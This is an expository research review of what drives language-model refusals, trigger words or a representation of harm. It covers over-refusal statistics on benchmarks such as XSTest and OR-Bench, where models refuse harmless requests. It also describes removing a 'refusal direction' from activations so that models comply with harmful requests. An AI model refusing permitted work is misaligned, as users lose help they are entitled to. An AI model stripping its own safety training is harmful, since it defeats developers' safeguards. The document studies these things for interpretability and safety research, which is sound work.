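# Whether a language model's refusal rests on trigger words or on a representation of harm

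## What a refusal could rest on, and where in the model to look

Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and to refuse requests that could help someone do harm. A refusal alone does not show what in the request caused it. The model may have reacted to an alarming word, such as "bomb" or "kill", or it may have estimated internally that answering could hurt someone. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks, offers methods for distinguishing these two causes.

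"How do I kill a Python process?" is a routine question about ending a running program, but it contains a word also used in threats. "How do I stop a Python process?" means the same thing without that word. "What could I put in my roommate's tea so that he sleeps until noon?" contains no alarming word, but a helpful answer would help someone drug him. A model that relied on trigger words would refuse only the first request, while a model that relied on a representation of harm would refuse only the third. Most harmful requests also contain alarming words, so both models would refuse them.

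Refusing the first request would be an over-refusal, or false refusal, because the request is harmless. Current models rarely make this mistake on the older tests but still make it often on the newer ones. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and counted a response as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which are written to sound dangerous. They refused 6.2% to 32.8% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a more adversarial set of harmless prompts, and 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject.

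Developers' own tests can produce much lower refusal rates. Anthropic reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that Claude Opus 5, without a system prompt, refused 0.09% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. Jordan measured 15.7% for the same model on FalseReject. The gap probably reflects the prompts more than the model, since FalseReject is one of the test sets that still lead models to refuse harmless prompts, while Anthropic's prompts are a broad sample across 16 policy areas and seven languages.

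Some of the refusals a user sees don't come from the model, so looking inside the model can't explain them. On OR-Bench-Hard, a separate classifier run by the provider stopped 17.4% of the prompts to Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%, so by Jordan's count the classifier accounted for nearly three quarters of these refusals.

### Four possible grounds

A refusal could depend on a particular word in the request, the topic, the form of the request, or an estimate of the harm an answer would do. Each possibility predicts a different result when one of these properties changes and the others stay fixed.

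If refusal depends on the word "kill", replacing it with "stop" should lower the refusal rate even though the user wants the same thing, and adding "kill" to an unrelated harmless request should raise it. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, observed both effects in eight open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters, though the effects varied considerably in size between models. Words therefore have some influence on refusal, but it remains unclear how they influence it and how much of a typical refusal they explain.

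A topic can be sensitive without any single word being alarming. A model that refused by topic would decline to say who wrote the first book on opening locks without a key, but would answer the same question about bicycle repair. It would also refuse to translate or rephrase a text on a sensitive subject. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) uses a test set that can reveal this behavior, in which each prompt applies one of five tasks, such as translation, rephrasing or sentiment analysis, to a separate piece of content. The paper counts any refusal of a benign task as over-refusal, however sensitive the content is. This definition is disputable, because translating a working recipe for a poison does make the recipe available to new readers.

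Jordan has fairly strong evidence that topic alone does not explain many refusals. The experiment used 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused a request for something usable, such as instructions, code or a text to send. Each request was rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic. In 263 cases, the model did not refuse the rewritten request in any of four fresh attempts. If the rewriting had made no difference, this would have happened by chance in about 29 cases. But asking for an explanation changes the form of the request and also usually makes the answer less dangerous.

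Form means what the user wants done with the subject, such as giving the steps, explaining, confirming or writing a message. No model refuses every request that begins "how to make", so form can matter only in combination with something else. Zhang and colleagues took 57 harmless prompts where phrases such as "what steps" or "without getting caught" seemed to be driving refusal. When they deleted the phrase, refusal fell by 4 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. But "without getting caught" also says something about the user's purpose. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) provides a purer test of form. It examined 13 cases where a model refused a proposition put as a statement but did not refuse the same proposition put as a question, or as a question that was then affirmed. The researchers selected those cases for the mismatch, so the results show that form can matter but not how often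 it does.

If refusal rests on a representation of harm, it should stay the same when only the wording changes, and it should change when the likely consequences of answering change, even if the wording barely does. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a 2025 article on safety training, gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, and who may be planning a holiday show, doing a school project or building explosives. The response of a model that relied on a representation of harm would depend on which purpose the rest of the conversation suggested. A test of this can't fully separate purpose from wording, because telling the model about a different purpose requires some different words.

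A refusal can rest on more than one of these grounds, and their relative influence may differ between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared four models and found that refusal tracked harm in two of them, OLMo and GPT-OSS, though the evidence for GPT-OSS was only correlational, while the evidence for OLMo was causal. In a third model, refusal tracked moral content more broadly, and the results for the fourth did not settle whether it tracked harm or moral content. A result from one model family is therefore weak evidence about another.

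### Why a word is also evidence

Words differ in how closely their meaning is tied to harm. "Bomb" occurs more often in dangerous requests than "garden" does, and a careful human reader would take that into account too. Some words name the harm itself. When Zhang and colleagues looked for harmless-sounding synonyms to put into harmful prompts, they found none for about a quarter of the prompts. Their examples include "self-harm" and "bomb". Rewording requests like these cannot separate the word from the harm.

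A more exact way to draw the contrast is to ask whether the word still matters once the model's estimate of harm is given. Write $w$ for the presence of the word and $h$ for the estimate. A refusal rests on harm alone if

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid h, w) = P(\text{refuse} \mid h).$$

The word may still raise or lower $h$, as any evidence may. But the equation rules out a trigger word in the strict sense, which raises the chance of refusal without changing $h$.

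Experimenters who edit prompts control the actual harm of a request, but $h$ is the model's estimate of that harm, and the two can differ. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process. The word "kill" may have triggered the refusal directly, or it may have made the model overestimate the harm and refuse as it would any request it judged harmful. The over-refusal is the same in both cases, but a developer would want to remove the shortcut from word to refusal in the first case and improve the model's comprehension in the second.

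Internal measurements do not always clearly support one explanation either. The forum post *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell* describes experiments on open-weight models of about nine billion parameters, in which two almost perpendicular activation directions controlled refusal for two categories of harm. One direction seemed to carry information about both the category of harm and vocabulary, while the other carried mostly information about vocabulary. The post is an informal progress report, and its authors say they cannot yet show that the two directions have different causes.

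### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most chat models are transformers, networks that process the tokens through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each token position the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the vector at position $i$ on entering layer $l$ is $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$, and the layer updates it in two steps:

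$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)}).$$

The first step, attention, brings in information from other positions. The second, a small network labeled MLP, transforms what is already at position $i$. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

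The subscript $1{:}i$ means that attention at position $i$ can draw only on that position and earlier ones. In "How do I kill a Python process?" the vector at "kill" therefore depends only on "How do I kill", so it cannot reflect that the thing to be killed is a program. Only later positions can combine the verb with its object.

The most useful positions to examine are those between the end of the user's request and the start of the reply. Chat software fills them with template tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. These tokens are identical for every request, so any difference between two requests in the vectors at these positions must come from the text before them. The model produces its first word at the last of these positions, and that word is often enough to commit it to refusing or answering.

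Zhang and colleagues measured how much the choice of token position matters. They appended either an alarming word or a neutral word of the same length to each of 96 prompts, using 24 pairs such as "bomb" and "garden", and subtracted the neutral version's vector from the alarming version's. In Qwen3.5-4B, the model they studied most closely, the difference at the appended word's own position was mostly specific to that word and barely predicted whether refusal would rise (a rank correlation of about 0.2). At the last two template tokens, the correlation was 0.65, and the differences for different alarming words shared a large component. The appended word came at the end of the prompt, so its own position already had access to the whole request, but its effect on refusal appeared at later positions.

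### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues introduced the measurement from which much of the later work starts. They ran a model on a set of harmful requests and on a set of harmless ones, recorded the residual stream at each layer and each template position, and took the difference between the two averages:

$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{\mathbf{t} \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(\mathbf{t}) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{\mathbf{t} \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(\mathbf{t}).$$

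Each set held 128 requests. The formula yields one candidate vector for every combination of layer and position, and the researchers tested these candidates on further requests. The refusal direction is the candidate that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little other change in behavior.

Removing this direction from 13 open-weight models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, made them refuse far fewer harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

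What the formula cannot do is say whether the direction stands for words or for harm. The harmful requests came from collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers assembled to test safety, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. The two groups differ in vocabulary, in topic, often in form, and in harm. Suppose, as a simplification, that each of these properties adds its own vector to the residual stream: $\mathbf{a}$ for alarming words, $\mathbf{b}$ for topic, $\mathbf{c}$ for form and $\mathbf{d}$ for harm. Whatever the two groups have in common cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

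$$\mathbf{r} = \Delta_{\text{word}}\,\mathbf{a} + \Delta_{\text{topic}}\,\mathbf{b} + \Delta_{\text{form}}\,\mathbf{c} + \Delta_{\text{harm}}\,\mathbf{d},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average difference between the groups in that property. None of the four differences is zero, so $\mathbf{r}$ is a blend, and a single blend does not determine its ingredients. To isolate $\mathbf{d}$ one would need harmful and harmless requests that match in everything else, which is the reason for paired prompt sets such as XSTest.

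The trials that add or remove the vector do not solve this problem. They show that a vector chosen for its effect on refusal has that effect, but not which property of an ordinary request pushes the residual stream along it. The yoga reply mentions danger, but a model pushed into refusing may just produce the explanation that usually accompanies a refusal.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same formula to prompts grouped by whether the model refused them. This ties the direction more closely to behavior, but refused prompts will still tend to contain both more alarming words and more harm. There is also some doubt about how much a single direction captures. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguished eleven kinds of refusal, some of which have little to do with harm, such as declining an incomplete request. It found different directions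 for them, although steering along any of these had much the same effect. Other researchers have reported a separate harmfulness direction, at the end of the user's instruction, that encodes the model's judgment of harm separately from its decision to refuse.

### Information present and information used

Finding a representation of harm in the activations is easier than showing that refusal depends on it. Information is present at some point in the model if an outside classifier, called a probe, can recover it from the vectors there. The model uses the information if changing it, and nothing else, would change the reply. For example, the word "kill" is present at its own position from the start, because the model builds the first vector there from the token itself, but this does not show that the word causes refusals.

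The same caution applies to harm, because a model can contain information that a prompt is harmful without that information controlling whether it refuses. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that vary how much computation they spend on each token, reports that a probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one; guessing would give 0.5. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 registered as dangerous at layer 20 but still received a harmful answer. Even after the probe had identified a prompt as harmful, changing a single later decision about how to process it could turn a refusal into an answer, or the reverse.

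*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) makes the distinction for one component of Falcon-Mamba, a language model that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. The component is the step size, which governs how strongly each new token updates the summary. A probe could read harm from it very well, but the study concluded that the step size was "a readout rather than the controlling site" for refusal. In five base models of the related Mamba family, probes on the step size reached AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.99. Base models have not yet had the training that teaches a chat model to refuse, so a signal of this kind can exist before that training.

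## Changing the words while holding the harm fixed, and the reverse

The simplest way to test whether words or harm cause a refusal is to write a minimal pair, two prompts that differ in one controlled respect. A researcher sends each prompt to the model several times and compares how often the model refuses each one. Outsiders can run this test on closed models such as Claude and Gemini because it doesn't require access to the model's activations.

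### Two edits and a table with four cells

One kind of edit keeps the alarming word and removes the harm. For example, "How do I kill my neighbor?" becomes "How do I kill the weeds in my garden?", or a question about how to make an explosive becomes one about how to detect it. A model that responded only to the alarming word would refuse both versions equally often, so if it refuses the harmless version less often, something else in the request also affects refusal.

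The opposite edit removes the trigger word but keeps the harm. For example, "How do I drug my roommate?" becomes "What can I put in my roommate's tea so that he sleeps until noon?" A model that relied only on harm would refuse both versions equally often. When Zhang and colleagues replaced words in harmful prompts this way, Qwen3.5 models stopped refusing some of them.

Neither edit is enough alone. Suppose a model refuses 30% of harmless prompts that contain "kill". The word may be responsible, but the model might refuse just as many harmless prompts about weedkiller that don't contain it. A crossed design closes this gap by including every combination of word and harm. The refusal rates in this example are invented:

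| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming word present | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Alarming word absent | 0.70 | 0.01 |

The word effect is the difference between the rows, averaged over the two columns. The harm effect is the difference between the columns, averaged over the two rows:

$$\text{word} = \frac{(0.95-0.70)+(0.30-0.01)}{2} = 0.27, \qquad \text{harm} = \frac{(0.95-0.30)+(0.70-0.01)}{2} = 0.67.$$

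This imaginary model responds to both, and more than twice as strongly to harm. The interaction measures whether the word matters more in one column than in the other:

$$(0.95-0.70)-(0.30-0.01) = -0.04.$$

It is close to zero, because the word raises the refusal rate by 25 percentage points for harmful requests and 29 points for harmless ones.

The interaction depends on the scale, however. Many studies analyze refusals with logistic regression, which works with log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of percentages. In the harmful column, the word raises refusals from 70% to 95%, which multiplies the odds by about 8 and adds 2.10 to the log-odds. In the harmless column, it raises them from 1% to 30%, which multiplies the odds by about 42 and adds 3.75, so the interaction is −1.65. A near-zero interaction in percentage points therefore doesn't show that the model processes word and harm independently.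 If a model refuses every harmful request with or without the word, a ceiling effect also hides any influence of the word in the harmful column.

### Where the method comes from

Researchers developed these edits for simpler classifiers, before chat models existed. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to turn negative movie reviews into positive ones and vice versa. The workers had to make the new label true, keep the text coherent and change nothing unnecessary. A recurrent network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the revised ones, where guessing would score about 50%. It had learned cues that happened to accompany praise or criticism, such as a film's genre. When trained on both kinds of review, the same network reached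 81.7% on the originals and 92.0% on the revisions.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, turned the idea into a test for models. Experts make small edits to an existing test example, usually to change the correct answer, and the edited versions form a contrast set around the original. A model counts as consistent on a set only if it gets every member right. In a contrast set for refusal, a model that answers the weeds question fails the set if it also answers the one about the neighbor.

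Gardner and colleagues also noted that such sets have only negative predictive power, which is their main limit. A failed pair shows a fault, but a model that passes every pair may still react to a word that nobody tested. They advised writing the edits without looking at any model's answers, since otherwise the set will reflect that model's peculiarities.

### XSTest and the reading of over-refusal as a response to words

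*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) applies contrast sets to refusal. It contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words that also have a harmless meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others place violence in a video game, ask for definitions or ask about historical atrocities. The researchers also made 200 unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible, for example from "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

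The first tests included Llama 2, Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model of 2023. With its original system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, it fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% of the same prompts. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Röttger and colleagues attributed the over-refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models had become too sensitive to certain words, probably because those words had appeared mostly in unsafe requests during safety training.

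XSTest alone cannot establish that explanation. Its pairs keep the alarming words and vary the harm, so they fill only the top row of the table, and measuring the effect of the words requires the bottom row too. Some of the refusals also fit another explanation. When a user asked how to kill someone in *Call of Duty*, Llama 2 refused to explain how to do so "whether in a video game or in real life", which suggests that the model had detected the harmless setting and refused anyway. GPT-4's full refusals were concentrated in questions about fictional characters' private details, and it refused 52% of those questions. Oversensitivity to a word such as "password" could produce that pattern, but so could a general rule against revealing personal data.

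A later experiment shows that safety training can create a trigger word. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) used 256 harmful requests and five words common in such requests: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each version of the training data, only the roughly 51 responses to requests containing one chosen word explicitly refused. The other responses explained the problem with the request without explicitly refusing. The resulting models complied less often with harmless requests containing the chosen word, while their compliance with the other test requests stayed largely the same. Because the researchers controlled which word was paired with refusal, this is better evidence of cause than XSTest's refusal rates, though it comes from a deliberately uneven data set and not from the training of any released model.

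Current models refuse almost none of the safe prompts in XSTest. Each model that Jordan tested in August 2026 refused between one and seven of the 250, too few to show which types of wording still cause refusals. The prompts have also been public since 2023, so developers may have trained on them or on similar ones. A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped reacting to trigger words.

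### OR-Bench and the cost of scale

Writing pairs by hand is slow, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the work. It used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, to generate 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and rewrite each one into five harmless prompts that might still provoke a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. The resulting dataset contains 80,000 prompts judged safe, including a hard subset of slightly more than 1,000 that several leading models refused, and a separate set of 600 harmful prompts.

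OR-Bench's rewriting changes too much to produce minimal pairs. In one example from Cui and colleagues, "how to kill a person" becomes a request to describe making a realistic prop knife for a play. The rewrite drops the word "kill" and changes almost everything else, so comparing refusals of the two prompts would not isolate any one property. OR-Bench is therefore better suited to measuring how often a model over-refuses than to finding out why.

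Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also refused more of the hard harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. We would expect this if the models differed mainly in how cautious they were and much less in how well they told the two kinds of prompt apart. The correlation doesn't favor either explanation of refusal, because a stricter threshold would raise both refusal rates whether the model applied it to a count of alarming words or to an estimate of harm.

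Newer models still differ in caution, but some separate the two kinds of prompt much better. In Jordan's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 32.8% of the hard harmless prompts and 96% to 98% of the prompts in three harmful collections. Gemini 3 Flash refused 7.0% of the hard harmless prompts and 82% to 95% of the harmful ones.

The hard subset may also contain prompts that are really harmful. Cui and colleagues estimated that up to about 1.8% of the prompts their moderators passed as safe would be harmful. Out of 80,000 prompts, that is as many as 1,440, more than the whole hard subset. Choosing prompts because several models refuse them would tend to pick out these misclassified prompts, so some of the refusals that the hard subset counts as errors may be correct. Gardner and colleagues advised against this kind of selection by model behavior.

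### Keeping the task and changing the purpose

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) returned to closely matched prompts in *OpenSafeIntent*, but varied the user's purpose instead of an alarming word. Each of their 115 sets contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, where a dual-use request could serve either purpose. For example, a user might ask how to check whether a door lock resists picking, for their own house, for no stated reason, or for a neighbor's house. Four paraphrases of each dual-use prompt bring the total to 805 prompts.

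For each set of prompts, GPT-5.4 first restated the topic as a neutral task and then wrote three versions with the same specificity and complexity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that the purposes were right, that the prompts were parallel and that no obvious wording gave the purpose away. Four human annotators agreed that all the retained sets kept to a single topic, and judged that 92.8% of them sounded natural.

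The benign version calls for full help, the dual-use version for limited help, and the malicious version for a refusal or redirection. Uppaal and colleagues scored the answers of 20 models for safety and helpfulness. They counted a model as consistent on a triplet only if all three of its answers were safe, the same all-or-nothing rule that Gardner and colleagues used. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 gave three safe answers on more of the triplets. It also had the highest average utility, 0.56, compared with an average of 0.42 across all models. Utility is scored from 0 to 1, and an unsafe answer scores 0.

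Models almost never refused the dual-use prompts outright, so counting only refusals would have missed most of the variation. Many answers were general and left out instructions, but the graders still judged 58% of these unsafe. When a model instead turned the request into a safer task and answered that concretely, they judged only 19% of the answers unsafe.

The paraphrases change the wording but keep the meaning. On average, 53% of the sets of five dual-use wordings received only safe answers, 21% received only unsafe ones, and the remaining 25% received a mix. A model that relied only on the harm of answering should not switch between wordings. Some of the switching may be chance, however, because many of the models ran at their default temperature, which lets answers vary between runs. Jordan resubmitted harmless prompts that a model had refused, four times each with the wording unchanged,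 and between 2% and 15% of them, depending on the model, drew both refusals and answers. Pairs with only one answer per prompt can therefore show differences that the edit did not cause.

Changing a request's stated purpose does not always affect refusal. Jordan rewrote requests into 88 pairs that differed only in whether the answer would benefit other people or the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8% of the requests meant to benefit others and 76.5% of those meant to benefit the user, a difference well within chance. That is reasonable if the content would be equally dangerous whoever it was meant to benefit.

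### Tests that cross words with harm

In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) built a test set of requests that pair a background sentence that sounds alarming or innocuous with a question whose answer is dangerous or safe, covering all four combinations. GPT-4o wrote the sentences and the researchers filtered them by hand, keeping 150 groups of four requests. They tested 12 open-weight models and concluded that models rely too much on how a request sounds and neglect the consequences of answering it.

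Their main results cover the two cells where sound and consequence disagree. These cells are enough to show which of the two effects is larger, because the harm effect minus the word effect always equals the refusal rate for harm without the word minus the rate for the word without harm. In the invented table, $0.67 - 0.27 = 0.70 - 0.30$. Applying this to four of the models, and treating every dangerous request that a model did not answer as refused, gives:

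| Model | Alarming but safe: refused (%) | Innocuous but dangerous: refused (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 38.19 | 79.72 | 41.53 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 46.21 | 83.22 | 37.01 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 64.57 | 82.14 | 17.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8.67 | 16.22 | 7.55 |

The difference is positive for all 12 models, so each of them responded more to the danger of the question than to the alarming background. The figures support the claim that these models overreact to how a request sounds, since Llama-3-8B refused almost two thirds of the safe requests with an alarming background. They don't support the stronger claim that the models neglect consequences. If anything, they understate the role of harm, because the background sentence also conveys the user's intent, which is evidence about harm, and the calculation counts its whole effect as an effect of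 wording.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports a pre-registered test that crossed harmful content with trigger words, using 120 prompts per cell. Harmful content predicted Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals more strongly than trigger words did, with logistic coefficients of 5.12 and 2.20. However, the harmless prompts with trigger words came from a different collection than those without.

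### What else an edit changes

These comparisons all rely on an edit changing only what the researcher meant to change. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that edits usually change more than that. Replacing a word also affects grammar, word frequency and tone, so it is hard to say exactly how the meaning has changed. "How do I terminate my neighbor?" avoids the word "kill", but it also sounds like a line from a film. If a model refuses it less often, the cause could be the missing word, the odd tone or the suggestion that the user may not be serious.

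Telling editors to change as little as possible doesn't remove the problem, because they can follow that instruction in many ways. When Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two editors, only about a quarter of the positions changed by either editor were changed by both. Two researchers removing the harm from the same request could likewise produce different pairs, and therefore different estimates of the harm effect.

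One remedy in *Compared to What?* is to make the same change in several ways and see whether the effect is stable. For "kill", a researcher could try "stop", "end" and "shut down" in turn. *RATE* (2024) offers another, which its developers designed for reward models, the models that score answers during training. A language model first rewrites a text $x$ to remove the property of interest, giving $x'$, and then rewrites $x'$ to put the property back, giving $x''$. The researcher compares the two rewrites and leaves the original out:

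$$\text{effect} = y(x'') - y(x'), \quad \text{not} \quad y(x) - y(x').$$

Here $y$ is the score, or the refusal rate in a study of refusal. Both $x'$ and $x''$ show traces of machine rewriting, such as tidier grammar, and these largely cancel, but only if both rewrites have the same side effects. That is doubtful when a model softens the whole request while removing an alarming word.

Some harms, such as self-harm, have no neutral name, so they cannot appear in the cell for harmful requests without the alarming word. Other harms can be described indirectly, but such descriptions are harder to understand. A model may answer the question about the roommate's tea because the alarming word is absent, or because it fails to work out that the roommate hasn't agreed to be sedated. The refusal rate falls in both cases, but only in the first did refusal depend on the word.

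Removing the alarming word may also leave other triggers behind. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refused harmless parts of them, such as a mention of an ordinary event or a phrase asking for help. It refused less often as the researchers reworded these parts to be less like the training requests. If a researcher removes "bomb" but leaves such a phrase in place, the model may keep refusing, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it is responding to harm.

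Topic can have the same effect. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts at several levels of risk. In the standard version, Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 91.7% of its responses to 12 benign prompts, each asked five times, and in all of its responses to borderline prompts. With refusal rates this high on harmless requests, a researcher who replaced a single alarming word or modestly changed the harm would see almost no effect from either edit. The subject of biology, which neither edit changes, might account for most of the refusals.

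### Who decides what is harmful

The columns of the table depend on labels, and language models supply most of the labels in the larger test sets. Cui and colleagues noticed that their moderators were oversensitive to certain keywords and sometimes marked harmless prompts as toxic, which is the same fault the test set is meant to detect. To work around this, they had Mistral 7B, a model without safety moderation, answer each flagged prompt. If the moderators judged the answer safe, they returned the prompt to the safe set.

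Without such a correction, a judge that reacts to trigger words makes the tested model look less sensitive to them. The judge mislabels the most alarming harmless prompts as harmful, so refusing them counts as correct. The remaining harmless prompts are milder and the tested model is less likely to refuse them, so the measured effect of the words shrinks. The bias would be largest when the judge and the tested model have had similar safety training.

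People also disagree about borderline cases, so human labels don't fully solve the problem. Uppaal and colleagues asked annotators to rate the harm in answers on a scale from 0 to 3. For dual-use prompts, one annotator's score differed from the average of the others by 0.56 points, and the automatic grader's score differed from the human average by 0.78. For malicious prompts, both differences were below 0.3. The labels are least reliable for ambiguous requests, where a small change in wording is also most likely to change a model's response.

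The method used to detect refusals can introduce word effects too. Many studies search responses for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Röttger and colleagues found that this method counted GPT-4's reply to a question about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the reply began with condolences. In Jordan's data, phrase searching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the two judge models, because GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. Phrase searching undercounted Claude Opus 5's refusals, at 7.0% compared with 11.5% from the judges, because they were more conversational. If an alarming word only made a model open with an apology, a study using this method would wrongly conclude that the word caused a refusal.

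### From a change in behavior to a cause inside the model

Even if a researcher solved all these problems and found exactly the four rates in the invented table, the rates would not show whether the word affects refusal directly or only by raising the model's estimate of harm, $h$. Suppose $h$ takes a different value in each cell, and the model refuses with probability 0.95, 0.70, 0.30 or 0.01 at those values. The estimate alone then reproduces the table exactly, including the word effect of 0.27, although the word influences refusal only through $h$. More prompts would make the four rates more precise but would not distinguish between the two explanations.

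Uppaal and colleagues took the dual-use prompts that a model had answered unsafely and showed them to the same model again, without its answer. They asked it whether the right response would be unrestricted help, limited help or a refusal. If the model chose unrestricted help, they concluded that it had failed to detect the risk. If it chose limited help or a refusal, they concluded that it could recognize the risk but had not acted on it. Both kinds of failure were common, and GPT-5.4's failures were more often of the second kind.

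This is useful evidence that a model's response to a request can conflict with its own assessment of that request. But asking for a safety assessment changes the prompt, and may lead the model to account for risks that it did not account for when it simply answered. To find out how the model assessed the request when it first answered, researchers have to measure its activations while it processes the original prompt.

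## Probes for harm and the controls that reveal word counting

A probe trained on a model's activations can estimate how the model assessed a request without any change to the prompt. But the activations also carry information about the words in the prompt, so the probe may predict harm from the words alone.

### How to train and score a probe

A researcher starts with prompts that people or other models have labeled harmful or harmless, runs the language model on each one, and records the vector $\mathbf{x}$ at a chosen layer and token position. Logistic regression, a common choice of probe, then looks for a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and an offset $b$ that make

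$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)}}$$

close to 1 for the harmful prompts and close to 0 for the harmless ones. The language model itself does not change. The probe's score, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$, depends only on how far $\mathbf{x}$ extends along $\mathbf{w}$, so training a linear probe amounts to choosing a direction in activation space.

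The researcher then tests the probe on prompts outside the training data. Accuracy is the share of prompts that fall on the correct side of a threshold, usually a score of zero. AUROC measures only whether harmful prompts tend to score higher than harmless ones, so a probe can rank prompts fairly well and still have a useless threshold. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest and set thresholds that caught 90% of its unsafe prompts. The same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench, because those prompts received lower scores overall.

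Probes easily reach high accuracy when the test prompts come from the same collections as the training prompts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. They combined one harmful collection with one harmless collection, held back a fifth of the prompts for testing, and used the last token's vector at the last layer as the probe's input. Accuracy exceeded 98% for every combination.

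As with the refusal direction, any difference between the two collections could produce such a score, whether or not it relates to harm. A vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, and Wang and colleagues used at most 500 prompts from each collection, so many different boundaries fit the training labels perfectly. The fitting procedure tends to pick one that uses the largest differences between the collections, and nothing in it favors differences related to harm.

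### What words alone can predict

The cheapest control is a lexical baseline, a classifier that sees only the text. One old example, Naive Bayes, counts how often each word occurs in the harmful and harmless training prompts. For a new prompt with words $v_1,\dots,v_n$ it computes

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{P(v_i\mid\text{harmful})}{P(v_i\mid\text{harmless})}$$

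and labels the prompt harmful if the total is positive. A word that is 50 times as frequent in harmful prompts adds 3.9 to the total, whatever sentence it appears in. With single words and pairs of adjacent words as input, this classifier reached accuracies of 0.84 to 1.00 on Wang and colleagues' collections, and most were above 0.95.

Other data sets have the same weakness. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for a word-count classifier on data for detecting toxic language and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. *ObserverBench* (2026), a set of tests for interpretability methods, dropped one test for this reason. The task was to distinguish dangerous help with a security topic from harmless discussion of the same topic, but word counts were enough to solve it, even for a family of topics outside the training data.

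A good baseline score shows that words are enough to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in the data set, but not that the probe uses them. If every harmful prompt in a collection contains "bomb" and no harmless one does, a probe that tracks harm perfectly and a probe that tracks only the word give the same answer to every prompt. Wang and colleagues treated the similar scores as a hint that the probes rely on surface patterns, then tested that separately.

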